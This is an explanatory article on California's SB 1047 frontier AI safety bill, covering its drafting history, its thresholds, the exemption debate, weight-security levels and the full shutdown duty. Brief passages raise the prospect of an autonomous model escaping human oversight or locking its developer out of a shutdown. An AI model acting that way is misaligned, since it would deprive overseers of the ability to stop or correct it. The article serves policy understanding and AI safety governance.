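# Pre-training safety and security protocols under California SB 1047, and the change from reasonable assurance to reasonable care

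## SB 1047 and its path through the California legislature

Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047), the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 California bill on the safety of the largest artificial intelligence (AI) models. Both houses of the state legislature passed it at the end of August, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. The bill would have required a company, before training one of these models, to secure the model against theft and misuse, build the means to shut it down promptly, and adopt a written safety and security protocol, a binding document on how the company would manage the risk of catastrophe. The company would have had further duties before using or releasing the model.

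The bill's text changed a good deal over seven months. The enrolled bill, the version both houses approved and sent to the Governor, is the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024). The change that drew the most comment came in August, when the standard for developers moved from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care".

### Author, sponsors and opponents

Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, wrote the bill, with Senators Roth, Rubio and Stern as coauthors. In California a bill's "sponsor" is usually an outside organisation that promotes it and often helps to draft it. The sponsors of SB 1047 were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action, and Encode Justice, a youth advocacy group. The Action Fund is the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that in 2023 published a one-sentence statement ranking the risk of extinction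 from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority.

Wiener had already proposed the idea in an earlier bill, SB 294. According to *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation*, that bill would have required AI laboratories to test their most advanced models for safety risks and tell the state how they planned to respond to any they found. Wiener announced SB 1047 in *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence*, where he stressed that its duties would not apply to startups with less powerful models. He paired those duties with CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and small companies.

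Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers, supported the bill. Trade associations, including the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Chamber of Progress, opposed it, mainly over liability. In a coalition letter of 23 August, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2024) objected that the bill punished developers for harm done with models that others had built from theirs, and that this would stop companies from releasing large models openly.

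### The danger the bill addressed

In its findings, the legislature named "novel threats to public safety and security", such as biological, chemical and nuclear weapons and weapons for cyberattack. The enrolled bill does not mention extinction, but the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on 18 June, does. The analysis opens with a letter in which current and former employees of AI companies warned of a loss of control over autonomous systems.

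The committee acknowledged that the bill addressed future dangers from models more advanced than any then known. It estimated that the most advanced models of the day used roughly a tenth of the computing power that would bring a model within the bill. Staff wrote that it was "possible, but unlikely" that the model behind ChatGPT could cause harm on the scale the bill addressed. To support acting anyway, they quoted the Center for New American Security, a Washington think tank, which had argued that AI moves faster than lawmaking and that rules written after the first concrete harm would almost certainly come too late. The analysis gives no example of a model that had come close to causing such harm, so it offers little to persuade someone who doubts that the harms are coming.

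### Critical harm

The whole bill turned on one defined term. A "critical harm" was any of the following, if a covered model (one above the bill's size and cost thresholds) or a derivative of it caused the harm or "materially enabled" it:

- mass casualties from the making or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, where the model carries out the attack or provides precise instructions for it;
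- mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from a model that acts with limited human oversight and does something that would be a crime if a human did it, provided that the crime is one requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence (or is soliciting or aiding such a crime) and that the conduct results in death, great bodily injury, or damage to or loss of property;
- other grave harms to public safety and security of comparable severity.

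The weapons category has no dollar threshold as an alternative to mass casualties, so a chemical attack that ruined a city's economy but injured few people could have qualified only under the last category, if at all. The legislature did not define "mass casualties" or "materially enabled", so a court would have had to interpret both terms, as well as "comparable severity".

Three exclusions narrowed the definition of critical harm. The first removed harms from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get from public sources other than a covered model or its derivatives. For example, an injury would not have counted if someone caused it by misusing standard textbook chemistry that a model had repeated. The second removed harms from a covered model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the other software's ability to cause the harm. This would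 have excluded harm from a hacking tool that used a covered model only to translate its menus. The third removed harms that the developer's own creation, storage, use or release of the model had neither caused nor materially enabled.

The exclusion for public information replaced a broader one. Before June, the bill used the term "hazardous capability" and counted a harm only if it would have been significantly more difficult to cause without a covered model. The Assembly committee's staff thought this far too generous to developers. Under that test, they argued, the maker of a robot that went on a stabbing spree could answer that anyone can pick up a knife. They substituted a narrower test about publicly accessible information but admitted that it was imperfect, partly because it did not address information that reached the internet from another advanced AI. The words "from sources other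 than a covered model" in the enrolled bill partly fix this, but only for models large enough to be covered.

### How a large model is made

SB 1047 attached different duties to different stages in a model's life. Initial training uses most of the computing power. The developer runs a very large amount of text or other data through a program containing billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, and the training procedure gradually adjusts the weights to improve the program's outputs. Fine-tuning means adjusting the weights of a trained model with additional data, for instance to make it follow instructions or to specialise it in law.

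Fine-tuning can require very little data. The Assembly committee's staff compared leaked figures for GPT-4, which they warned might not be reliable, with OpenAI's advice to customers. By those figures, the initial training used about 13 trillion tokens (the word fragments that such models process). OpenAI advised that 50 to 100 examples were enough to begin changing a model's behaviour, which is roughly 200,000 tokens, or about one 65-millionth of the initial training data.

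Evaluation tests what a model can do, including whether it can do dangerous things, and whether its safeguards hold. A company may then use the model internally, for example to write software, before any customer sees it. The company can release the model in two main ways. It can keep the weights on its own servers and sell access, or it can publish the weights so that anyone can download, run and alter the model. Once the weights are public, the company has no practical way to recall them.

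The enrolled bill required developers to meet its security, shutdown and protocol duties before initial training. Before using the model for anything beyond training and evaluation, or offering it to the public, they had to assess whether it could cause a critical harm, keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to implement safeguards. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the bill prohibited the use or release. This second set of duties also covered internal use, so a company would have had to complete the assessment before its own engineers could start working with a newly trained model. The bill then required yearly audits, yearly statements of compliance, and reports of safety incidents within 72 hours.

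A developer cannot test a model before it exists, so it could only prepare before training. The legislators behind the bill spent much of 2024 arguing with industry over how much certainty the law could reasonably demand at that stage.

### Developers and derivatives

A "developer" was an individual, company or other nongovernmental body that performed the initial training of a covered model. The definition counted a sufficiently large fine-tune as initial training. A firm that fine-tuned somebody else's covered model beyond the threshold would therefore have become the developer of a new covered model, with its own duties to meet before it began fine-tuning. A business that only built an app on another company's model would not have been a developer.

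Earlier versions of the bill defined a developer as anyone who "creates, owns, or otherwise has responsibility for" a model, but exempted several groups, including computing clusters. The Assembly committee's staff wondered whether OpenAI could avoid the bill's requirements by buying a cluster and training its next model there, and replaced the definition.

A "covered model derivative" was an unmodified copy of a covered model, a copy with modifications other than fine-tuning (such as access to new tools), a copy fine-tuned below the threshold for a new covered model, or a copy combined with other software. Unmodified copies were included to close another loophole. Derivatives had previously been exempt from most of the bill, so a company could have copied its own model onto different machines and called the copy a derivative. From June, the developer was responsible for both the model and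 its derivatives. Some duties, such as shutdown, covered only the derivatives that the developer controlled. The duty to test for risk covered all derivatives, including copies that other people might download and alter.

In the June text, the class for fine-tuned copies covered every fine-tune below the computing threshold. The enrolled bill added that the fine-tuning must have cost more than $10 million. Read literally, a copy that somebody fine-tuned for $50,000 was neither a new covered model nor a derivative, unless they also combined it with other software. This may have been a deliberate concession to developers worried about other people's modifications, or a drafting error. Either way, it would have mattered less than it seems, because the protocol had to explain how testing dealt with "post-training modifications", which the bill defined to include fine-tuning at any cost.

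### Versions and votes

LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists twelve printed versions of the bill, and FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) gives the date and vote for each step. *California's SB-1047* (2024), by the law firm DLA Piper, summarizes the bill as Wiener introduced it, and the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) analyzes the March text.

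| Date in 2024 | Step | Main content or change |
|---|---|---|
| 7 February | Wiener introduces the bill | Safety determinations before training; a new Frontier Model Division in the Department of Technology; civil penalties |
| 20 March | First Senate amendment | Developers must decide before training, under penalty of perjury, whether they can rule out a "hazardous capability" |
| 8 April to 16 May | Four more Senate amendments | Revisions on the way to the floor, where the Senate passes the bill 32 to 1 on 21 May |
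| 5 June | Assembly amendment at Wiener's request | The text now has a $100 million cost condition for covered models and a "limited duty exemption" for models judged harmless |
| 20 June | Assembly amendment | The exemption goes; new definitions of critical harm, developer and derivative; compulsory audits; a Board of Frontier Models |
| 3 July | Assembly amendment | Changes from the Judiciary Committee, with which Wiener had agreed to rework enforcement and whistleblower protection |
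| 19 August | Assembly amendment | "Reasonable care" replaces "reasonable assurance"; the Frontier Model Division goes; penalties before harm become narrower |
| 22 August | Last Assembly amendment | Final edits, producing the text that both houses approve |
| 28 August | Assembly vote | Passes, 48 to 16 |
| 29 August | Senate vote on the Assembly's changes | Passes, 30 to 9 |
| 29 September | Veto | Newsom returns the bill unsigned |

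The Senate committees approved the bill with no votes against. Resistance grew in the Assembly, where the Appropriations Committee, which reviews what bills would cost the state, put it on hold on 7 August. The committee released it on 15 August, by 11 votes to 3, with the most important amendments of the year. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at one of the bill's sponsors, described these in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* as the result of productive talks with industry, academics and open-source developers. CCIA's coalition acknowledged that the latest changes dealt with the penalty of perjury and the timing of training, but said that most of its core concerns remained. Opposition in the Senate also grew despite the milder text, from one vote against in May to nine in August.

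The Assembly passed SB 1047 by 48 votes to 16, according to the official record, the California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2024), which lists the members on each side by name. Other published counts differ. Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly* gives 49 to 15, the Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024) gives 41 to 9, and Bloomberg Law's *AI Public Safety Risk Legislation Sent to California Governor* (2024) gives 41 to 7. Forty-one is a bare majority of the 80 seats, so the reporters may have taken their figures as soon as the bill had enough votes, before other members had voted. Counts of the Senate's final vote differ by one, with 29 to 9 from Wiener's office and Bloomberg Law and 30 to 9 in the legislative history.

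The legislature presented the bill to Newsom on 9 September. He vetoed it twenty days later, objecting chiefly that it singled out models by their size and cost. In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Senator Scott Wiener called the decision a setback for everyone who believes in oversight of massive corporations. The legislature did not override the veto.

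## Deciding before training whether the bill applied

Before a large training run, a developer would have had to work out whether the result would be a covered model. If not, it could have started training without making any of the preparations the bill required. Under the enrolled bill, this was mostly a matter of calculating whether the model would meet the thresholds. Until June 2024, the bill also let a developer above the thresholds argue that its model was harmless enough to escape most of the duties. That exemption proved much harder to write into law than the thresholds.

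### The thresholds for a new model

The enrolled bill covered a newly trained model only if it met two conditions. Training had to use more than 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), each a single arithmetic step such as a multiplication. That computing also had to cost more than $100 million at the average market price of cloud compute, meaning chips rented in someone else's data centre.

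The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* (2024) reports Wiener's case for the first number, 10^26. He argued that a model's average performance rises predictably with the computing power used to train it, although its performance on any one task is harder to predict. Safety tests of the largest existing models, which were well below the threshold, had found warning signs but no hazardous capabilities, so he thought it prudent to start testing for such capabilities above 10^26. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used the same number for its reporting requirements. Wiener's argument supports testing models of that size, but it does not show that models become dangerous at that size.

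Until June 2024, the bill also covered any model trained with enough computing power that it could be expected to match a 2024 model trained with 10^26 operations on common benchmarks (standard tests of ability). This performance test was meant to keep powerful models within the bill as training became more efficient. In *SB 1047 Sen. Approps. Coalition Oppose* (2024), an 8 May letter, Ronak Daylami of the California Chamber of Commerce objected on behalf of ten business groups that nobody could tell which models the test would catch. She added that size was a poor guide to risk, since a small model could be more dangerous than a large one. The Senate committee's staff shared the first concern and asked who would decide which benchmarks counted. In the 5 June text, the Legislature dropped the performance test and added the $100 million cost condition.

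Under the performance test, better training methods would have brought smaller and smaller runs within the bill. The cost condition reversed this trend, because cheaper computing would have taken larger and larger runs out of it. Supporters could now promise that the bill would not touch anyone who spent less than $100 million on computing, but it could no longer cover a powerful model that was cheap to train.

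### What an example run would have cost

Suppose a company plans a training run of 2 × 10^26 operations on chips that each perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second and rent for $2.50 an hour.

- Dividing 2 × 10^26 operations by 4 × 10^14 per second gives 5 × 10^11 chip-seconds.
- Dividing by the 3,600 seconds in an hour gives about 139 million chip-hours.
- At $2.50 each, those hours cost about $347 million.

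The run exceeds both thresholds, so the model would have been covered. A run at 10^26 operations needs half as many chip-hours, about 69 million, and costs about $174 million. If the price fell below about $1.44 per chip-hour, that smaller run would cost less than $100 million and the model would no longer be covered, regardless of its capabilities.

| Price per chip-hour (assumed) | Cost of 10^26 operations | Cost of 2 × 10^26 operations |
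|---|---|---|
| $2.50 | $174 million | $347 million |
| $1.44 | $100 million | $200 million |
| $0.72 | $50 million | $100 million |

The throughput and the price are both assumptions. The throughput is about 40% of the peak rate Nvidia gives for its H100, a common training chip in 2024, which is just under 10^15 operations per second. That is plausible because chips in a real run spend time waiting for data and fall well short of their peak. The price is less certain, since rents depend on the provider, the chip and the length of the contract, and $2.50 is a round figure standing in for the market average.

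At $2.50 an hour, the example run would pass the bill's $100 million cost threshold at either throughput. It would cost about $231 million if each chip managed 6 × 10^14 operations per second, and about $463 million at 3 × 10^14. The break-even price for a run at the 10^26 mark is more sensitive to throughput, at $2.16 an hour for the higher figure and $1.08 for the lower one.

### Why the developer assessed the cost, and why at the start

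The enrolled bill left the cost estimate to the developer, who had to assess it "reasonably" using prices at the start of training. The 5 June text had used prices "at the time of training". The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection changed the wording that month without explaining why, but the reason seems clear. A large run can last for months, and rental prices can change in that time. The developer had to meet its first duties before training began, so it needed an answer by then that later price changes could not overturn.

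Market prices also made the test the same for companies that rent chips and companies that own them. An owner pays no rent and could spread the cost of its chips over several years or projects.

Leaving the estimate to the developer suited the bill, which created no licensing system. No state official had to approve a run before it began, and only the developer knew how many operations it was planning. But the bill did not define "average market price". At the assumed throughput, a run of 1.1 × 10^26 operations takes about 76 million chip-hours, which cost $95 million at $1.25 each and $115 million at $1.50. If some providers charged the lower price and others the higher one, a developer could probably have defended either estimate. A court could have rejected a plainly contrived estimate but would have had little basis for deciding a close case.

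The number of operations was also only a plan at this stage. The enrolled bill had no rule for a company that planned a run of 9 × 10^25 operations and then extended it past 10^26. Under a literal reading of the bill, that company would have trained a covered model without the required preparations, which it could not have made afterward. A careful developer would therefore have complied whenever a run might come close to the threshold.

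### The thresholds for fine-tuning

A company would have become the developer of a new covered model by fine-tuning only if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost of more than $10 million. At the example's throughput and price, that many operations cost about $52 million, so the operations threshold would have decided most cases. The $10 million condition would have mattered only if the price fell below about $0.48 per chip-hour.

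Wiener added the $10 million condition in August to reassure open-source developers, who build on models that others have published. According to Calvin, no agency could lower that figure. He also said the amended bill counted only the fine-tuning that a person did themselves, because a published model may already have had an unknown amount of fine-tuning by the time someone downloads it. Calvin expected ordinary common law to deal with groups that split a run between them to stay under the threshold.

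Under the 5 June text, a fine-tuned model counted as a new model if the fine-tuning used more than 25% of the computing power that had gone into the original. The person doing the fine-tuning therefore had to know how much computing power the original had taken, and the bill required the original developer to supply that information. Later in June, the Assembly committee replaced the percentage with a fixed number, which was simpler to apply.

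The fine-tuning threshold was also high. The committee's staff pointed out that the original developer would be responsible for its model's safety through fine-tuning that used up to nearly a third of the original computing power, and they doubted that anyone could guarantee safety after that much fine-tuning. Since even a small amount can change a model's behaviour, they expected that the threshold might have to change as evidence came in.

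### Who could change which number

From 2027, the Government Operations Agency, an existing state body, would have updated the two thresholds for computing operations every year, subject to approval by a new board.

| Threshold | Starting value | Who could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Operations, new model | More than 10^26 | The agency, from 2027 |
| Cost, new model | More than $100 million | The legislature, apart from yearly inflation adjustments from 2026 |
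| Operations, fine-tuning | At least 3 × 10^25 | The agency, from 2027 |
| Cost, fine-tuning | More than $10 million | The legislature, apart from yearly inflation adjustments from 2026 |

The agency would have had to consider the computing power used to train models identified as reasonably likely to cause critical harm, the thresholds in federal rules, and the views of academics, industry, the open-source community and government. If it missed the 2027 deadline, the initial thresholds would have stayed in force until it acted.

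The agency could have raised the operations threshold as far as the evidence justified, but the fixed dollar amounts limited the effect of lowering it. At the example's throughput and price, $100 million buys about 5.8 × 10^25 operations. Even if the agency had lowered the threshold to 10^25, the figure in the European Union's AI Act, the bill would still not have covered training runs below about 5.8 × 10^25 operations.

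The Assembly committee's staff thought a model trained with 10^25 operations might one day be able to cause a critical harm, and they presented the power to update the thresholds as the answer. But at the example's price, such a model would cost only about $17 million to train, so the cost condition would have excluded it. The staff did recognize this problem for 10^26 models, and wrote that the legislature might have to act if their cost fell below $100 million and they proved dangerous. Newsom complained of a similar gap in his veto.

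### The early escape route

From February the bill let developers of covered models exempt themselves from most of their duties by making what it first called a "positive safety determination". The March text required a developer to decide before training whether it could make one. The developer had to be able to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one, while allowing for a reasonable safety margin and later modifications to the model. A hazardous capability (roughly, the ability to enable a critical harm) counted even if it emerged only after outside experts had fine-tuned the model to bring it out.

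A developer that made the determination certified it under penalty of perjury to the Frontier Model Division, a state office that version of the bill would have created. The developer could then skip the security, shutdown and protocol duties.

Under the 5 June text, a covered model could qualify for an exemption before training if its general capability would be no greater than that of a model below the thresholds that "manifestly" lacked hazardous capabilities, or of another model that was already exempt. A company that planned to use 1.2 × 10^26 operations to reproduce what a rival had safely built with 8 × 10^25 might have qualified without testing anything. A company training the most capable model yet could not have qualified this way, because no existing model would have been as capable.

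The bill excused an honest mistake if the developer reported it within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it complied with the ordinary duties. An exemption did not protect a developer who had overlooked a reasonably foreseeable risk. A risk counted as reasonably foreseeable if another developer of a comparable model or the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had already identified it by the time of release.

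In the text of 16 April, the California Legislature renamed the determination a "limited duty exemption" and changed "shall determine" to "may determine", so a developer no longer had to consider the question. Daylami called the new name "a distinction without a difference" in her letter. This was a fair description of the test, which had barely changed, and of the duties of a developer who did not qualify. She also argued that industry was still working out which practices counted as the guidance developers had to follow, and that nobody could reach the certainty needed to sign under penalty of perjury. In June the legislature replaced "reasonably exclude the possibility" with "provide reasonable assurance", the standard the bill already applied to the protocol.

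### The catch-22

The most widely repeated objection to the exemption was that it made training impossible. In a March coalition letter to the legislature, the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber, 2024) argued that developers could not train a model until it qualified, but could not test whether it qualified until they had trained it. CalChamber called this a "perpetual catch-22". In June, a group of organisations and individuals made a similar complaint in the *CA SB 1047 AI bill coalition letter* (2024), which treated the exemption as a demand that developers guarantee, before training, that nobody could misuse their models.

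The Chamber was right that a frontier developer could not know what its model would be able to do without training it, but wrong that the developer had to qualify for the exemption before training. The Senate Judiciary Committee's staff had answered the second point by early April. The bill required a developer to "determine whether it can make" a positive safety determination, and a developer that could not make one could still train. The staff expected this to be the usual outcome. Such a developer first had to put the security measures, the shutdown capability and the protocol in place. After training, it had to test the model, and it could claim the exemption if the results were good enough.

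The company in the example would have had little use for the exemption before training. No model of 2 × 10^26 operations existed in early 2024, so it could not have cited a safe equivalent. It would have prepared, trained the model, and perhaps qualified for the exemption on the test results before release. The June letter's "guarantee" was also an overstatement, because the exemption was optional and the 5 June text stated that reasonable assurance did not mean "full certainty or practical certainty".

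The Chamber had a better argument available. Up to and including the 5 June text, a developer without an exemption also had to refrain from training if there remained an unreasonable risk that someone, or the model itself, might be able to use the model's hazardous capabilities to cause a critical harm. The developer had to judge whether it met this condition before it started training, without a model to examine. It could rely on its safeguards to meet the condition, but there was still room for dispute about the dangers of a model that did not yet exist. The enrolled bill kept the ban for use and release but not for training.

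### Why the Assembly committee abolished the exemption

The Assembly committee removed the exemption in the amendments printed on 20 June. Its staff quoted the Chamber's catch-22 argument and agreed that developers were in "an impossible position", although Senate staff had rejected the argument in April. The Assembly staff found it confusing that the bill asked developers to assess a model before it existed. They also thought that if models above a certain size were inherently risky, as the rest of the bill assumed, it made little sense to exempt some of them entirely.

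The point about untrained models is a good reason to abolish the exemption before training, but it does not apply to the exemption after training, when the developer would have had test results. The case for abolishing both assumes that size implies risk, and the staff were not certain of that. In the same analysis, they wrote that models trained with 10^26 operations might turn out to be "completely harmless", and that testing them rigorously might make no sense in five years, when far larger models existed. Without an exemption, a developer could not have escaped the duties by showing that its own model was harmless. It would have had to wait for the state to raise the threshold for everyone, or for computing to become cheap enough that its next model cost less than $100 million.

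The Chamber and its allies therefore got rid of a provision they had attacked since March, but its removal made the bill stricter, because every developer of a covered model now had to make the full set of preparations before training.

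## Securing the model and preparing to shut it down

The first two duties before training were to protect the model against attackers and to build the means of switching it off.

### The wording of the security duty

The enrolled bill required "reasonable administrative, technical, and physical cybersecurity protections" against unauthorized access to the model, misuse of it, and unsafe post-training modifications. The protections had to be appropriate to the model's risks, including those from "advanced persistent threats or other sophisticated actors".

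Administrative protections are rules about people, such as who may handle the weights and how many colleagues must approve a copy. Technical protections include encryption and limits on the data that can leave a network. Physical protections include guards, locks and searches for hidden devices. These matter even to a company with excellent software, because a $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of a device (RAND, 2024).

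Unauthorized access includes hacking by outsiders and copying of the weights by employees without permission. Misuse is a separate danger because the person may be authorized to use the model, like a paying customer who asks it for help with a weapon. The California Legislature defined the third danger, post-training modification, broadly as any change to a model's capabilities. Its examples were fine-tuning, giving the model tools or data, removing safeguards, and combining it with other software.

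SB 1047 defined an advanced persistent threat as an adversary with sophisticated expertise and significant resources that attacks in several ways, including deception and physical entry, typically to gain a lasting foothold from which to steal information or sabotage an organisation. Security specialists usually use the term for state-backed hackers, but a rich criminal group would also have met the bill's definition.

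The duty covered the model and the derivatives the developer controlled, but not the know-how behind them, which can be almost as valuable. According to RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), some training techniques can leak through a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen. A rival that learned a technique this way would not have gained access to the model, so the developer would not have breached the duty.

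The unsigned *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* stresses that the bill did not prescribe particular protections. Developers had to consider industry best practices and guidance from bodies such as NIST, and decide for themselves how much security was enough.

### How much security was "appropriate"

RAND's 2024 study offered a scale that could have helped with this judgment. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, listed 38 ways of stealing weights, and estimated which kinds of attacker could carry out each one. From this they derived five security levels, each defined by the attackers a system could probably stop. The table's examples for levels 1 to 4 come from RAND, and those for level 5 come from the draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026).

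| Level | Attackers the system could probably stop | Examples of protections |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Multifactor login; access logs; basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers; guarded data centres; outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disloyal employees | Several people must approve sensitive access; software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying them hard; sweeps for hidden devices |
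| SL4 | Most standard operations by the leading state hacking groups | Isolated storage; hardware that limits how fast data can leave; no personal devices near the weights |
| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | A network with no outside connections; only approved, signed code near the weights; shielded buildings; two-person access |

The bill's reference to advanced persistent threats suggests SL4 or SL5, because SL3 is not meant to stop a leading state's hackers. But the word "reasonable" suggests a lower standard. Thiergart and colleagues describe the adversary at SL5 as the equivalent of 1,000 experts working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. Their group, the SL5 Task Force, aims to make that level achievable by 2028 or 2029, so a court could hardly have called a developer unreasonable for not reaching it in 2025. A fair reading of the bill seems to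 be SL3 for a model of modest danger and SL4 for one that a state would badly want to steal, although RAND warned that its levels were not a compliance standard.

RAND's scale also covers only the theft or copying of weights. It excludes misuse through legitimate access and most forms of tampering, so a developer could have reached SL4 without adequately guarding against the other two dangers in the bill.

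The scale has nevertheless come into common use. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) recommends it alongside NIST's cybersecurity standards and notes that RAND's SL3 includes NIST's rules for protecting sensitive government information held by contractors, or an equivalent. A developer that followed NIST guidance, as the bill asked it to consider doing, would therefore already have met part of SL3.

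### What one developer says it can withstand

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published enough about its security to compare with this scale. Under its own "AI Safety Levels" (ASL), it moved in May 2025 from ASL-2 security, which defends against opportunistic theft of weights, to ASL-3, which is meant to hold against sophisticated non-state attackers. Its policy, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), lists attackers including criminal groups, corporate spies, the company's own employees, and state-sponsored programs that use broad, untargeted techniques. The list leaves out states that devise new attacks for a particular target. ASL-3 is therefore close to RAND's SL3.

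*Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* (Crouse, 2025) reports that one of the ASL-3 measures limits how much data can leave Anthropic's systems. The limit works because the weights of a frontier model are so large, in the terabytes according to RAND. A two-terabyte file takes about four and a half hours to copy over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. At a hundredth of that speed it takes more than 18 days, which gives the security team far longer to notice a theft.

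In a passage dated February 2026, Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap promises to keep these protections rigorous but adds that the company "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers". In May, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks, which Thiergart and colleagues make central to SL5, would be feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototypes of isolated environments and planned to run some models in them soon, but had done little work on the matching physical security. According to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the blogger thezvi, the company's 2026 policy names SL4 in its recommendations for the whole industry.

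If a leading developer recommended SL4 for everyone but described its own protections in terms closer to SL3, the state could have cited the recommendation as evidence of what was appropriate under the bill. The company could have replied that no competitor had done better, and that a single firm may not reasonably be able to afford what the industry ought to achieve together.

### Why security had to come before training

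A model's weights exist as soon as training starts, though at first they are close to random and useless. Developers save a copy of them, called a checkpoint, at regular intervals so that a hardware failure does not destroy weeks of work, and somebody could steal any of these files.

These files become valuable early in a run. The example run of 2 × 10^26 operations would take about 58 days on 100,000 chips at the throughput assumed before. On the third day it would pass 10^25 operations, the Assembly committee's estimate of the computation used to train the most advanced models of mid-2024. The law firm Foley & Lardner cited a higher estimate for the largest model of that time, 5 × 10^25 operations, which the run would pass after about two weeks. A half-trained model is usually weaker than one whose developer planned to stop at that point, because the settings change during a run. Even so,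 a thief could get a model comparable to the best of the previous generation well before the run ended.

An early checkpoint is also likely to lack safeguards, since developers generally train models to refuse dangerous requests after the main run. Even with a finished model, a thief can often remove the refusals. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), many safeguards are built into the weights, so whoever holds the weights can produce a fully unconstrained copy. The theft also cannot be undone. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly.

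Some protections also take too long to add later. Thiergart and colleagues concentrated their first draft on buildings, hardware and staff vetting because a company must plan these years ahead. A developer that found its model was dangerous in the second month of a training run could tighten its passwords within a day but could not rebuild its data centre that quickly.

Because of this timing, the developer had to decide what security was "appropriate in light of the risks" of a model that did not exist yet. The sensible response was to prepare for the most dangerous model the run might plausibly produce. Anthropic did something similar when it adopted ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4 without having determined that the model needed it. But Anthropic did so at release, when it had a finished model to examine. A company following the same policy before training would have paid for some protections that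 turned out to be unnecessary.

This applied even to a developer that intended to publish its weights. The bill allowed release only if testing found no unreasonable risk of critical harm, so the developer had to protect the weights until then in case they could not be released. Securing copies of a model is pointless only once anyone can download it, as RAND notes.

### What a full shutdown had to stop

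The bill required developers to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown", which meant stopping a covered model's training, and stopping the operation of the model and all derivatives that the developer controlled. For a typical company, this would have included the training run, the servers answering customers, and any copies its own engineers were using. The bill did not specify when developers had to carry out a full shutdown, and left them to set those conditions in their safety and security protocols.

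The bill defined neither "promptly" nor "controlled". Control is clear when a developer runs a model on its own machines, and fairly clear when it rents them. It is less clear when a customer runs a licensed copy in its own data centre, because the developer might have a contractual right to demand that the customer stop but no technical way to shut the copy down. A careful developer would have required a remote means of shutdown in such arrangements or treated them as a form of release.

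Operators of large computing clusters would have had a matching duty: once a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the operator would have had to be able to shut down any resources being used to train or run models under that customer's control. If a developer rented its machines, the cluster operator could therefore also have stopped the run. This would have helped if the developer refused to act, or if an attacker or the model itself had locked the developer out.

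### Copies that other people had downloaded

Open-source developers feared that the shutdown duty would make it illegal to publish weights, because a developer that had to be able to stop every copy of its model could never let anyone download one. MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* describes the concern that only closed models could comply.

The earliest wording gave some grounds for this. Until June, a full shutdown covered all copies and derivatives on computers within the "custody, control, or possession" of "a person", which, read literally, could mean anyone. The blogger thezvi argued in *SB 1047 Is Weakened* that the bill had never been meant to cover other people's copies of open models. That was probably the intention, but a company deciding whether to publish weights worth hundreds of millions of dollars would want more certainty.

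The 5 June text narrowed the phrase to machines held by the original developer or a computing cluster operator. It also excluded models obtained under a licence that was neither granted at the licensor's discretion nor negotiated separately, which describes a standard open-source licence. CalChamber still objected that the exclusion was hard to interpret and insufficient, and argued that liability should rest with the person who intended the harm.

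Later that month the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection dropped the licence language and limited the duty on derivatives to those the developer controlled. Its staff explained that a developer could build the shutdown capability into the hardware that trains or runs a model, so the model itself would not need a "kill switch". The enrolled bill also limited the duty on the original model to cases where the developer controlled it.

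| Subject | 5 June text | Assembly committee's June text | Enrolled bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required protections | Administrative, technical and physical | The same | The same, but "reasonable" |
| Dangers named | Unauthorized access, misuse and unsafe modification, including theft, accidental release or escape of the weights | Unauthorized access, misuse and unsafe post-training modification | The same as the committee's text |
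| What a full shutdown stops | Copies held by the original developer or a cluster operator, except under standard public licences | "Any of" training, a covered model, and derivatives the developer controls | "All of" training, the model if the developer controls it, and derivatives it controls |
| Effect on critical infrastructure | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | The developer must take it into account |

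Changing "any" to "all" closed a gap. Under the committee's wording, a developer that could stop its training run but not its public service might have claimed a full shutdown capability.

These amendments resolved the objection to the shutdown duty, but the debate over the bill continued. In August, the Los Angeles Times (2024) reported that Meta's state policy manager was still worried about the bill's effect on open-source innovation. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) listed the scope of the "kill switch" among the provisions that opponents had misdescribed. By then the critics were wrong about the shutdown duty, although they could still object to the developer's responsibility for testing how others might modify a published model.

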